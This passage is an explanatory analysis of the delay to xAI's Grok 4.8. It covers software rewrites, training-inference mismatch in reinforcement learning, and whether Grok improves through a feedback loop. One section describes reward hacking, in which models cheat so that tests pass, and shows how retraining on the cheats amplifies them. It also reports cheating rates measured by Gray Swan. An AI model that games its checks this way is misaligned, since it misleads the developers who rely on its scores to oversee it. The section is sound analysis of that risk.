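The software rewrite could explain the entire delay. Reinforcement learning depends on two programs that must calculate nearly the same probabilities for what the model will write. xAI reportedly replaced both, and a fault in programs like these can go unnoticed for hundreds of training steps.

### What xAI replaced

JAX can transform programs as well as run them, according to Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX*. An engineer writes the calculation that turns text into a penalty, and JAX derives from it a second calculation that gives the direction to adjust each parameter. JAX also compiles both into code for a particular chip and can divide the work among many chips.

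SGLang speeds up inference by grouping requests into batches, so the chips can process many at once, and by storing intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess a whole conversation at every turn.

xAI seems to have replaced the training software first. Costello (2026), in *xAI and 10X Training*, quotes a post from May in which Musk wrote that SpaceX had "almost finished writing V1.0" of a training stack in C. (BestHub's report that C had already replaced JAX was therefore a little early.) Its design matched one cluster of 220,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, and Musk put the potential gain in speed over JAX at more than tenfold. An inference stack in C, meant for RL, was apparently still only a plan in late May, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026). Musk's explanation in November concerned this later part of the work.

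No xAI engineer appears to have described the new stack in public. xAI has advertised for a *Software Engineer, Kernels/CUDA (C++)* to write and tune low-level programs for its chips, but the advertisement doesn't mention JAX, SGLang or Grok 4.8.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Take the `median` task again, with eight attempts.

1. The inference engine, which holds a copy of the parameters, writes the eight attempts one token at a time. It records the probability it gave to each token it chose.
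2. The grader scores the attempts.
3. The training engine, which has its own copy of the parameters, reads each finished attempt all at once. It recomputes the probability of every token, then adjusts the parameters according to the rewards.
4. The new parameters go back to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

For a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the transfer at the end moves about five terabytes. Faults in this transfer can be hard to see, because machines that keep the old parameters still write sensible code, but with an earlier version of the model.

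Developers use one engine to write attempts and another to read them. An engine has to write one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, but it can read all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel. Each engine is fast at its own job, and the two do their arithmetic in different orders.

### Why the two engines disagree

The order of addition matters because computers round. Many models run in a number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 does the same. But if the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. Two engines with the same parameters can therefore do the same sum correctly and get different answers.

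The same engine can give different results for the same input, because it may split its sums differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang at its standard settings, and its answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When a training engine recomputed the probabilities of tokens from ordinary inference engines, only 1.0% to 47.7% of the values matched exactly.

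The importance ratio measures how far apart the engines are. For an attempt of n tokens it is

ratio = (p₁ / q₁) × (p₂ / q₂) × … × (pₙ / qₙ)

where p is the training engine's probability for a token and q is the inference engine's. A ratio of 1 means the attempt is equally likely under both. Now suppose every token has a ratio of 0.999, a difference nobody would notice in a single token. Over 5,000 tokens the product is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The attempt is then less than 1% as likely under the training engine as under the inference engine, yet the software adjusts the parameters as if the model had just written it. The model is learning from attempts that are no longer quite its own.

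But rounding errors usually fall in both directions, so they mostly cancel. If each token is off by 0.1% up or down at random, the ratio for 5,000 tokens is typically within about 7% of 1. Larger deviations come from a consistent bias, such as a new program computing one operation slightly differently, or from rare tokens on which the engines' results differ sharply.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Grok 4.5 and probably Grok 4.8, have more of these sharp disagreements. They send each token to the few sub-networks that score highest for it, so a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks process that token (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*).

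### How much harm does it do?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports the cleanest test. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's to the last bit, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used alternative to SGLang, keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The reward reached 0.753 with VeXact.

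A smaller model in the same research failed more slowly. With vLLM and one common way of computing the update, its reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to almost zero after about step 1,665. A standard warning measure, the estimated distance between the old and new versions of the model, stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so engineers relying on it would have missed the early drop in reward.

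The mismatch doesn't always do harm. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of software for running RL, reports a run on a 4-billion-parameter model in which exact matching left the reward curve unchanged and slowed generation. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that rounding is only part of the problem, because the mismatch grows during training along with the noise in the adjustments. It proposes making smaller adjustments once the model's answers suddenly get longer, which it treats as an early warning.

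### Remedies

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16 itself. FP16 also uses 16 bits but devotes three more of them to precision, so the gaps between the numbers it can represent are eight times smaller. In FP16, the sum above would come to 1.0059 in either order. The paper reports that switching to FP16 virtually eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable.

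Other remedies leave the rounding alone and correct for it afterwards. Multiplying each token's adjustment by p/q is right on average, but a few enormous ratios can swamp everything else. Developers therefore cap the ratio at a fixed number, or ignore tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the training engine's confidence:

cap = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

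A token with a probability of 0.5 can count at most 2.15 times, and one with a probability of 0.99 at most about 1.02 times. The limit is tighter at higher probabilities because the same underlying disagreement moves the ratio much less when the engine is nearly certain, so even a small departure from 1 is suspicious.

They tested the remedies on three mixture-of-experts models. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests after RL, in per cent.

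| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Ignoring tokens outside a range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap based on confidence | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

FP16 barely helped, perhaps because finer rounding doesn't ensure that both engines select the same sub-networks. But Qi and colleagues had reported gains from FP16 on a mixture-of-experts model, so its benefit isn't settled. Yu and colleagues also developed the remedy that performed best in the table.

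Corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training finds the parameters that work best in the training engine, but users get responses from the inference engine. Only making the engines agree removes this problem, and that takes a lot of work. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) had to align the matrix multiplications, the attention mechanism, the normalisation steps, the encoding of word positions and the activation functions.

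It can also be slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for making an engine's output independent of its load reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that SGLang's developers lowered that loss to about 34%. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown to 3% more time per generated token and at most 18% more per RL step. Their run also stayed stable on a training recipe where the ordinary engine's run collapsed.

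A company that writes both engines itself can match them more easily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek wrote its own low-level programs so that pretraining, later training and inference produce bit-for-bit identical results, with little loss of speed. xAI could do the same now that it controls both engines, but nobody has reported whether it has. Until engineers have thoroughly checked a new pair of engines, the rewrite is as likely to introduce a mismatch as to fix one.

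### What xAI stood to gain

Musk said the rewrite was meant to increase speed, and xAI had plenty of room to improve. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that the company was using about 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival said that most competitors struggle to pass 40%, but that 11% was "appallingly low". KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, attributes the figure to xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, which would make it the closest thing to a statement from inside the company. *xAI Drops JAX, Builds Custom C Training Framework After <10% MFU*, on the machine-written site gentic.news, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for a similar figure, under 10% for the JAX software.

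Raising utilization from 11% to 40% would make training 3.6 times as fast. Costello, whose company sells a competing training stack, calculates that Musk's tenfold gain would require starting below 8%, because even excellent software reaches at most about 80%. His 80% figure comes from a test on eight chips, and reaching that level on 220,000 is much harder.

Better software also wouldn't fix every cause of the low figure. The Information notes that chips sit idle while researchers study their results, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* points to the mixture of chips in xAI's first large data centre. Meanwhile, the standard tools keep improving. NVIDIA reports that software updates made pretraining on the same GB300 machines 1.5 times as fast within six months.

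A faster training engine alone is not enough to speed up RL much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step takes 100 minutes, with 70 spent writing attempts, 20 adjusting the parameters and 10 on everything else. A training engine ten times as fast cuts the step to 82 minutes. If the inference engine also becomes three times as fast, the step takes about 35 minutes. That is presumably why xAI also replaced SGLang.

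In exchange, xAI gave up tools that many other companies use and debug every day. Without JAX or something like it, engineers have to write their own code to calculate the adjustments, and a mistake there may make the model learn less than it should without crashing anything. Costello warns that code tuned this closely to the hardware is fragile and hard to change for experiments. RL often requires such changes, as the length penalty in Grok 4.7 showed.

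Testing takes time too. If one step takes an hour, a fault at step 280 appears only after almost 12 days. Two failed runs of that length would take more than three weeks, not counting the time to find the fault.

### Was it the data or the software?

| | If data caused the delay | If software caused the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After pretraining | A pause while xAI rewrites examples and repeats SFT | A pause while engineers finish the engines, or an RL run that fails and restarts |
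| Other models | Those trained on the same examples wait | Every model on the new stack waits, including Grok 5 |
| In the beta | The same mistakes recur in certain kinds of task | Slow or unreliable service, or quality that drops as RL continues |

We can't tell from the public record how much of the delay came from the software rewrite and how much from the data cleaning. Either would produce a gap between the end of pretraining and the start of RL, which is the most likely reading of Musk's dates. We could learn more from the beta's test results, but none are public. Grok 5's absence is consistent with a software problem, though a much larger model would take longer anyway.

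The software rewrite is the more likely cause of most of the delay. Musk blamed it directly, the inference part was apparently still only planned in May, and a single round of data cleaning is too short to account for five or six weeks. But the release of Grok 4.7 in September counts against this explanation, because xAI must have had working programs for RL and inference that month. If those were the old programs, xAI could probably have used them for Grok 4.8 and accepted the lower speed, so waiting for the new software would have been a choice.

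Both causes can be real without their delays adding together. If the new examples took four weeks and the engines took six, and the two teams worked at the same time, the total delay would have been six weeks. Finishing the data sooner would not have shortened it, and having the engines ready on time would have shortened it by only two weeks.

Changing the data and the software at once also makes faults harder to trace. When the reward falls in the middle of an RL run, the cause could be a bad batch of examples, a mismatch between the engines or a badly chosen reward. To tell whether the data or the software was at fault, engineers would have to test both the old and new examples on both the old and new engines, which takes four runs instead of the usual one.

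## What could the "positive feedback loop" be, and is there evidence of one?

Musk may have meant any of four things, but probably meant the simplest, that Grok 4.8's scores were rising during RL. A stronger kind of loop exists at xAI, because Grok models write training data for later Grok models. But xAI has published nothing to show that this makes each improvement bigger than the last.

### Loop gain

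The strength of a feedback loop depends on its gain, r, which is the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the round before. Suppose a new model scores 5 points higher than the old one and then helps to produce its successor. If r is 0.6, the successor gains 3 points, the model after that gains 1.8, and so on. However many rounds follow, the total can't exceed

5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 points

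and the first five rounds already bring about 11.5 of them. If r is exactly 1, every round adds another 5 points. If r is 1.1, ten rounds add about 80 points and the gains are still growing. (A test score has to stop at 100%, but the ability behind it may not.)

So a loop can be real and still level off. It is hard to predict where, because the total depends so heavily on r. The total is 25 points when r is 0.8 and 50 points when r is 0.9. A measurement of 0.8, give or take 0.1, is therefore consistent with any total from 17 to 50 points.

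Measuring r from outside is harder still, because a company usually changes other things between rounds. If xAI doubles its computing power, the next gain may be larger even if the previous model contributed nothing. On DeepSWE, the fairest comparison between recent Grok models, Grok 4.7's gain was about half of Grok 4.6's. This ratio is an imperfect measure of r, but Grok 4.7's larger base and longer RL run should have made its gain bigger, so the result doesn't support a runaway loop.

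### Rising scores during RL

Musk said on 10 November that Grok 4.8's evaluation scores were improving during RL, EconoTimes reported. Scores normally do improve at this stage, and they tend to follow a known curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) on measuring it. They tested their models on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted this formula to the results:

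pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C is the computing used so far, M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The curve is a flattened S when plotted against the logarithm of computing. It fits well enough to use for forecasts. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, it closely predicted the next 50,000.

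The early part of such a curve can look like a runaway loop. The table shows an invented run with B set to 2. It starts at 20%, reaches its halfway point on day 10 and has a ceiling of 60%, using the same machines throughout.

| Day | Pass rate | Gain over two days, in points | Gain divided by the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 21.5% | 1.5 | |
| 4 | 25.5% | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 30.6% | 5.1 | 1.3 |
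| 8 | 35.6% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 40.0% | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 43.6% | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 46.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 |

An engineer who checked on day 6 would find that each gain so far had been larger than the one before. Musk made the remark when Grok 4.8 had reportedly just entered RL, so he may have been looking at this part of the curve.

The acceleration is also real. RL learns from the differences between good and bad attempts, and if a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p). That is about 0.01 when the model passes 1% of the time, 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. A model that fails most tasks therefore learns more from each batch of attempts as it improves. After 50% the effect reverses, and at 99% the variance is back to 0.01. In this narrow sense, nearly every early RL run contains a positive feedback loop, which ends as the tasks become easy.

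To matter for more than one run, a loop has to raise the ceiling, A. The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, so better data or a better base model can change A. A rising score within one run only shows that the model is getting closer to A. A bigger model helps a lot. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched and then passed Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

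Software can also raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues did the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely, to reduce the mismatch between the training and inference engines, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61. If xAI's rewrite reduced the mismatch between its own engines, Grok 4.8 could reach a noticeably higher ceiling than it would have on the old software, without any feedback loop.

Other developers describe a straighter line. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on MAI-Thinking-1, says that its RL method sustains "long, log-linear performance improvement". Log-linear means that every doubling of computing adds about the same number of points. If a run on a fixed set of machines gains 3 points between day 1 and day 2, it needs until day 4 to gain the next 3 and until day 8 to gain 3 more. Progress looks steady on a chart with a logarithmic computing axis, but it slows over time.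 Buying more machines postpones the slowdown. According to Khatri and colleagues, xAI had already increased its RL computing roughly tenfold between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

The straight line may be the middle of the S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes as approximations of the same process, in which RL shifts a model's preferences among the strategies it could use on a problem. The paper's forecasts held up to about twice the computing in mathematics but did less well in coding. Grok 4.8 is meant largely for coding and office work, so outsiders would have trouble predicting where it will level off even if xAI published its scores from the first weeks.

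Musk had also said much the same about an earlier model. In June he said that RL was steadily improving Grok 4.5, Free Press Journal reported. To show that Grok 4.8's run was different, xAI would have to publish dated scores on one unchanged test, along with the amount of computing used to reach each one. If the scores kept rising past the limit that the early results implied, something would have to be raising that limit.

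### Models that write training data

A model's output can also become training data for the next model. The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published the whole procedure in January 2025 and added scores for each stage in a *Nature* paper that September. The percentages below are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

1. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, with no SFT. This produced R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% but wrote answers that were hard to read.
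2. It collected a few thousand readable worked answers, some of them from R1-Zero and tidied up by people, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. That model scored 59.0%.
3. It applied RL on reasoning tasks, with a small extra reward for staying in one language. The score rose to 74.0%.
4. It had the resulting model write a large number of answers and kept only the readable ones that were right, a step called rejection sampling. This gave about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and similar subjects, went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the whole set. The score was 78.1%.
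5. It applied RL again, this time also rewarding helpful and harmless answers. The final model, R1, scored 79.8%.

Retraining started again from the base model, which had none of the parameter changes from RL, so the new model could learn what RL had taught the earlier model only through the examples the earlier model had written. The first round of RL had added 15 points, and retraining on the model's own answers followed by more RL added another 5.8. That is a loop gain of about 0.4, though one competition with 30 problems can't give a precise figure. R1 finished only 1.9 points above R1-Zero, so in mathematics the extra stages mostly recovered the points lost to the readable format, but they helped more in other subjects.

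Repeated rounds of training can even make a model worse. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an experiment that repeatedly had a model write solutions, kept those that passed a check, and retrained the original model on them. The model improved over several rounds in mathematics, but in coding it made most of its progress in the first round and got worse with further rounds, apparently because it was fitting a small set of problems too closely.

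xAI runs a loop of this type. SpaceXAI names Grok 4.3 as a source of synthetic data in the August version of its EU training summary, which covers Grok 4.5 and 4.6. The company's human tutors also used its models to create text and audio conversations that could go into Grok 4.5's training. Grok 4.5 then rewrote the SFT traces for Grok 4.6. So the loop has gone round at least twice, from Grok 4.3 to 4.5 and from 4.5 to 4.6.

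Musk has had this idea since at least 2025, when he planned to use the same loop to have Grok rewrite all of human knowledge. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* describes that plan.

xAI hasn't published how much the self-written data helped. Grok 4.5 also had a much larger base model and Cursor's data, so the examples written by Grok 4.3 could have contributed very little to its improvement. A fair, direct test of the loop would be to fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on examples from the older Grok and one on examples from the newer Grok, and compare them after RL.

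Training on examples from a competitor's stronger model could raise Grok's scores just as well, but it wouldn't create a feedback loop, because a better Grok wouldn't improve the competitor's next model. If xAI trained on Claude's answers, as The Information's sources said, Grok improved because Anthropic had improved Claude.

### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own unfiltered output can get worse with every round. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate text to replace the original, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process for several generations. The rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval buildings led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

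Rare material disappears first because of chance in sampling. If a model uses a good but unusual method in 1% of its answers, and the next model learns from 100 of those answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the method. Once it is missing, later generations can't relearn it from one another's answers. A sample of a million answers will almost certainly include a 1% method, but it still has a 37% chance of missing anything that appears in only one in a million answers.

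Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year with *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, arguing that the danger comes from throwing away the original data, which developers don't normally do. They worked this out exactly for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each round's synthetic data replaces everything before it, the error after n rounds is n times as large as with real data alone. If the synthetic data joins a growing pile that still includes the real data, the error is multiplied by

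1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds the error is 10 times the original in the first case and 1.55 times in the second. The batches matter less and less because the tenth one is only a tenth of the pile. Shumailov and colleagues' own results point the same way, since keeping just 10% of the original text in every generation prevented most of the damage.

Severe model collapse is therefore unlikely at xAI, because its main source of training data is still public material from the internet and other models check the traces that Grok writes.

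A milder narrowing is more plausible, and checking the answers doesn't prevent it, because correct answers can all use the same method. Cheng and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the model used three methods across its 16 attempts before RL and only one after.

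After RL, 12.7% of the answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in any of its 16 attempts at that question, so the change wasn't only a loss, though some of those strategies may simply have been rare. But in Cheng and colleagues' mathematical account, SFT reinforces only the strategies that appear in the examples, whereas RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training tasks. A company that fine-tunes a new model on answers from an RL-trained one passes on the narrower range of strategies. The next RL run then starts with more similar attempts and has less to learn from. This is one way r ends up below 1.

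### Cheating that passes the check

Reward hacking is a more serious problem because a loop can amplify it. A cheat that passes the tests looks like a success, so RL rewards it, and it may then go into the next model's training examples.

Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts, and cheats pass the tests 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 30% of the time. The developer keeps the attempts that pass and fine-tunes the next model on them. Since SFT copies the proportions in its training data, the next model's cheating rate matches the share of cheats among the kept attempts.

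| Round | Attempts that cheat | Score on the tests | Tasks really solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5% | 33% | 29% |
| 1 | 14% | 38% | 26% |
| 2 | 32% | 49% | 20% |
| 3 | 59% | 65% | 12% |
| 4 | 81% | 79% | 6% |

The score gains 5 points, then 11, then 16, so r is well above 1 for a while. The developer is right to see a positive feedback loop, but the loop triples the odds of cheating in each round, and the share of tasks the model really solves falls by four-fifths.

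Real developers would notice long before the fourth round, if only because people would read some of the answers. But a smaller fault can go unnoticed for weeks while the score rises. One example from xAI is Grok 4.7's length penalty, which likely caused that model's delay, according to IT之家.

Grok 4.7 also did badly when the security startup Gray Swan tested AI agents for cheating. In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse, at 62.8%. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was the lowest.

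Grok 4.7 may cheat much less often in ordinary work than in tests, because a company that tests for cheating is likely to choose tasks where cheating is possible, and many everyday requests don't allow it. A cheating rate also can't show which stage of training caused the cheating. But the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be due to chance.

None of these results come from Grok 4.8, which xAI hadn't released. Google's two models had very different rates, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. Grok 4.8 also has a new base model and revised SFT data. xAI may have removed traces that contain cheats as part of the clean-up, though nobody has reported this. The rising scores that Musk mentioned are a greater concern. If xAI graded Grok 4.8 with the same kinds of checks that it used for Grok 4.7, some of the rise could come from cheating, and scores that only xAI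 can see can't rule that out.

If xAI used Grok 4.7 to write examples for Grok 4.8, the filtering would have to be very good. If half of the traces contained a cheat and a filter removed 90% of those, about 9% of the remaining traces would still contain one. The true share would be lower if the tasks offered few chances to cheat.

### Data from users

A feedback loop can also run through a company's customers. Better models attract more users, whose data improves the next model. In August, *Grok 4.6上了牌桌，马斯克还差一部《奥德赛》* (AIX财经, 2026) applied this idea to Musk's companies. The social network X supplies users and current information, Cursor supplies real programming tasks and developers' feedback, and Grok goes back into both products, where it generates more data for training the next model. But the article argues that owning all these pieces doesn't yet mean the loop has closed. Tesla is a separate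 company, privacy rules limit what the businesses can share, and Grok 4.6 was still weak at finishing long tasks.

A feedback loop is most plausible in coding. xAI says it trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, and it pitched the model for coding and other agent work more than as a consumer chatbot, Axios reported. So the people who supplied the data were the kind of people xAI hoped to win as customers.

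Grok Bot could supply even better data. According to SpaceXAI, a Bot can follow along while its user does a job and then take the job over, and in some roles it leaves each message for the user to approve. A recording of the job is close to a ready-made SFT example, and the user's approval or correction is close to a reward. xAI hasn't said in its announcements whether it trains on either.

Bot data can hardly have affected the earlier models. xAI collected the data for Grok 4.6 no later than June 2026, apart from some later refinement. Grok Bot opened on 11 August, only six weeks before Grok 4.7 came out. If the Bots have improved any model much, it would have to be Grok 4.8.

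The evidence from user numbers is thin as well. Musk said in September that Grok Bot's user base was growing by about 100% a month, but PCWPlus pointed out that the company hasn't published detailed figures to support this. Growth alone wouldn't show that a better model was attracting people. Ten days after the launch, xAI added Grok Bot to several existing Grok and Cursor subscriptions, which would have increased its use even if the model hadn't changed.

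Rapid growth in data doesn't guarantee rapid growth in ability. Suppose a model fails 40% of its jobs, and each doubling of the data removes a tenth of the remaining failures. Three doublings would lower the failure rate to 36%, then 32.4%, then 29.2%. r is only 0.9, even though the data doubles each time. At that rate, a company needs exponential growth in its data just to keep its gains from shrinking quickly.

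xAI's competitors can run the same loop with more customers. In April, 1.9% of the businesses in a sample of customers of the payments company Ramp paid for xAI's products, compared with 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, according to AIX财经. That was before Grok 4.5 and before SpaceX bought Cursor, so the gap has probably narrowed. But if user data were the main source of improvement, Anthropic would have started with a large advantage. And a company can lose such data overnight, as Musk's promise in July to delete everything users had uploaded, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, makes clear.

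In October Musk planned to run some Grok Bot tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, presumably the hard ones, since the fast version of Grok 4.8 was for simple requests. Good results would help keep users, but using Claude weakens the feedback loop, because Grok would learn most from the jobs it can't yet do reliably. The traces from those jobs would be Claude's, and Anthropic's terms bar xAI from training on them.

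xAI could still keep the users' requests, subject to their privacy settings, and have Grok attempt similar jobs in RL. For that it would need a way to check the results, which is easy for code with tests and hard for a polite letter to a supplier. The plan also makes Grok Bot's growth harder to interpret. If Claude does the most impressive work, some of the new users are there because of Anthropic's model.

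xAI could publish monthly figures for the share of jobs that Bots finish without a correction, for Grok and Claude separately, to convince outsiders that the loop was working. The best sign would be faster improvement on the jobs Bot users often request than on other tasks of similar difficulty.

### Grok as a tool for xAI's engineers

In the last version of the loop, a model helps its developers build the next one by writing training software, constructing RL tasks or analysing experiments. People who worry about runaway AI progress have this version in mind, because it could in principle speed up every part of a company's research.

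Some of xAI's new software may come from such a loop. According to gentic.news, again citing SemiAnalysis, xAI built its custom C training framework with Grok Build. If so, an older Grok helped write the programs that train Grok 4.8. This is second-hand, and it is unclear how much of the code Grok Build wrote or how much time it saved.

Google DeepMind has published one of the few measurements of a complete loop. In May 2025 it reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write programs and automatic tests select the best ones, had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Gemini had therefore improved its own training, but a 1% saving adds hardly any ability, so the loop gain from that one discovery was close to zero.

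Figures for human productivity are larger and less reliable. In February 2026, for the safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its research staff how much the model increased their output. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or double the output. None thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work, though. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to prefer timed work to surveys.

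Even if programming speed really doubled, a project would shorten by less than half. If programming takes 30% of the time needed to build a model, doubling its speed saves 15% of the total, and infinitely fast programming would save only 30%. The rest of the time goes to work such as training runs, which a coding assistant can speed up only by making the software more efficient, as xAI's rewrite was meant to do.

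A strong feedback loop should shorten the gaps between comparable models, or produce bigger improvements in the same time, without a matching increase in staff and machines. So far, Grok 4.8 has been delayed instead, and Musk blamed the software that Grok Build reportedly helped to write. The delay doesn't refute the idea, because engineers often lose time building a tool and recover it later. Faster training of Grok 4.9 and Grok 5 would therefore be better evidence than anything about Grok 4.8.

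### Which meaning fits best?

| Possible meaning | Link to what Musk reportedly said in November | What xAI has published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores are rising during RL | Direct: he said so | No scores for Grok 4.8 |
| Grok writes data for the next Grok | Indirect: he mentioned revised SFT data | Its use for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, but not its effect |
| Users' data improves Grok | Indirect: some Bot users were to get access | That it may train on interactions with Grok, but no detailed user numbers |
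| Grok helps xAI's engineers | Indirect: he mentioned the new software | No measurements |

Rising scores fit Musk's phrase best. They are the only item in the table that he is on record as describing, and he was talking about a training run in progress, whereas the other loops take months and involve several models. In the first weeks of a run, gains would also grow from one check to the next. If he meant rising scores, he was describing a normal RL run in unusually grand terms.

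The best alternative reading is that the loop refers to training data Grok writes itself. This would make the phrase more accurate and connect it to Musk's remarks about the clean-up, because a better Grok can write and check better SFT examples, which then produce a better Grok. xAI demonstrably works this way. But nobody has reported Musk saying that Grok 4.8's revised examples came from Grok, and without the original post we can't tell whether he meant this.

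Musk's forecasts don't suggest that he had discovered something new, either. In September he attributed Grok's deficit partly to Anthropic's head start of about three years, and expected Grok to catch up with the leaders sometime in 2027, PCWPlus reported. In November he predicted that Grok 5 would pass Claude Opus 5.5 in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK. Someone who believed that r had risen above 1 might well predict that, but the new date was also consistent with his September forecast, because it still fell in 2027.
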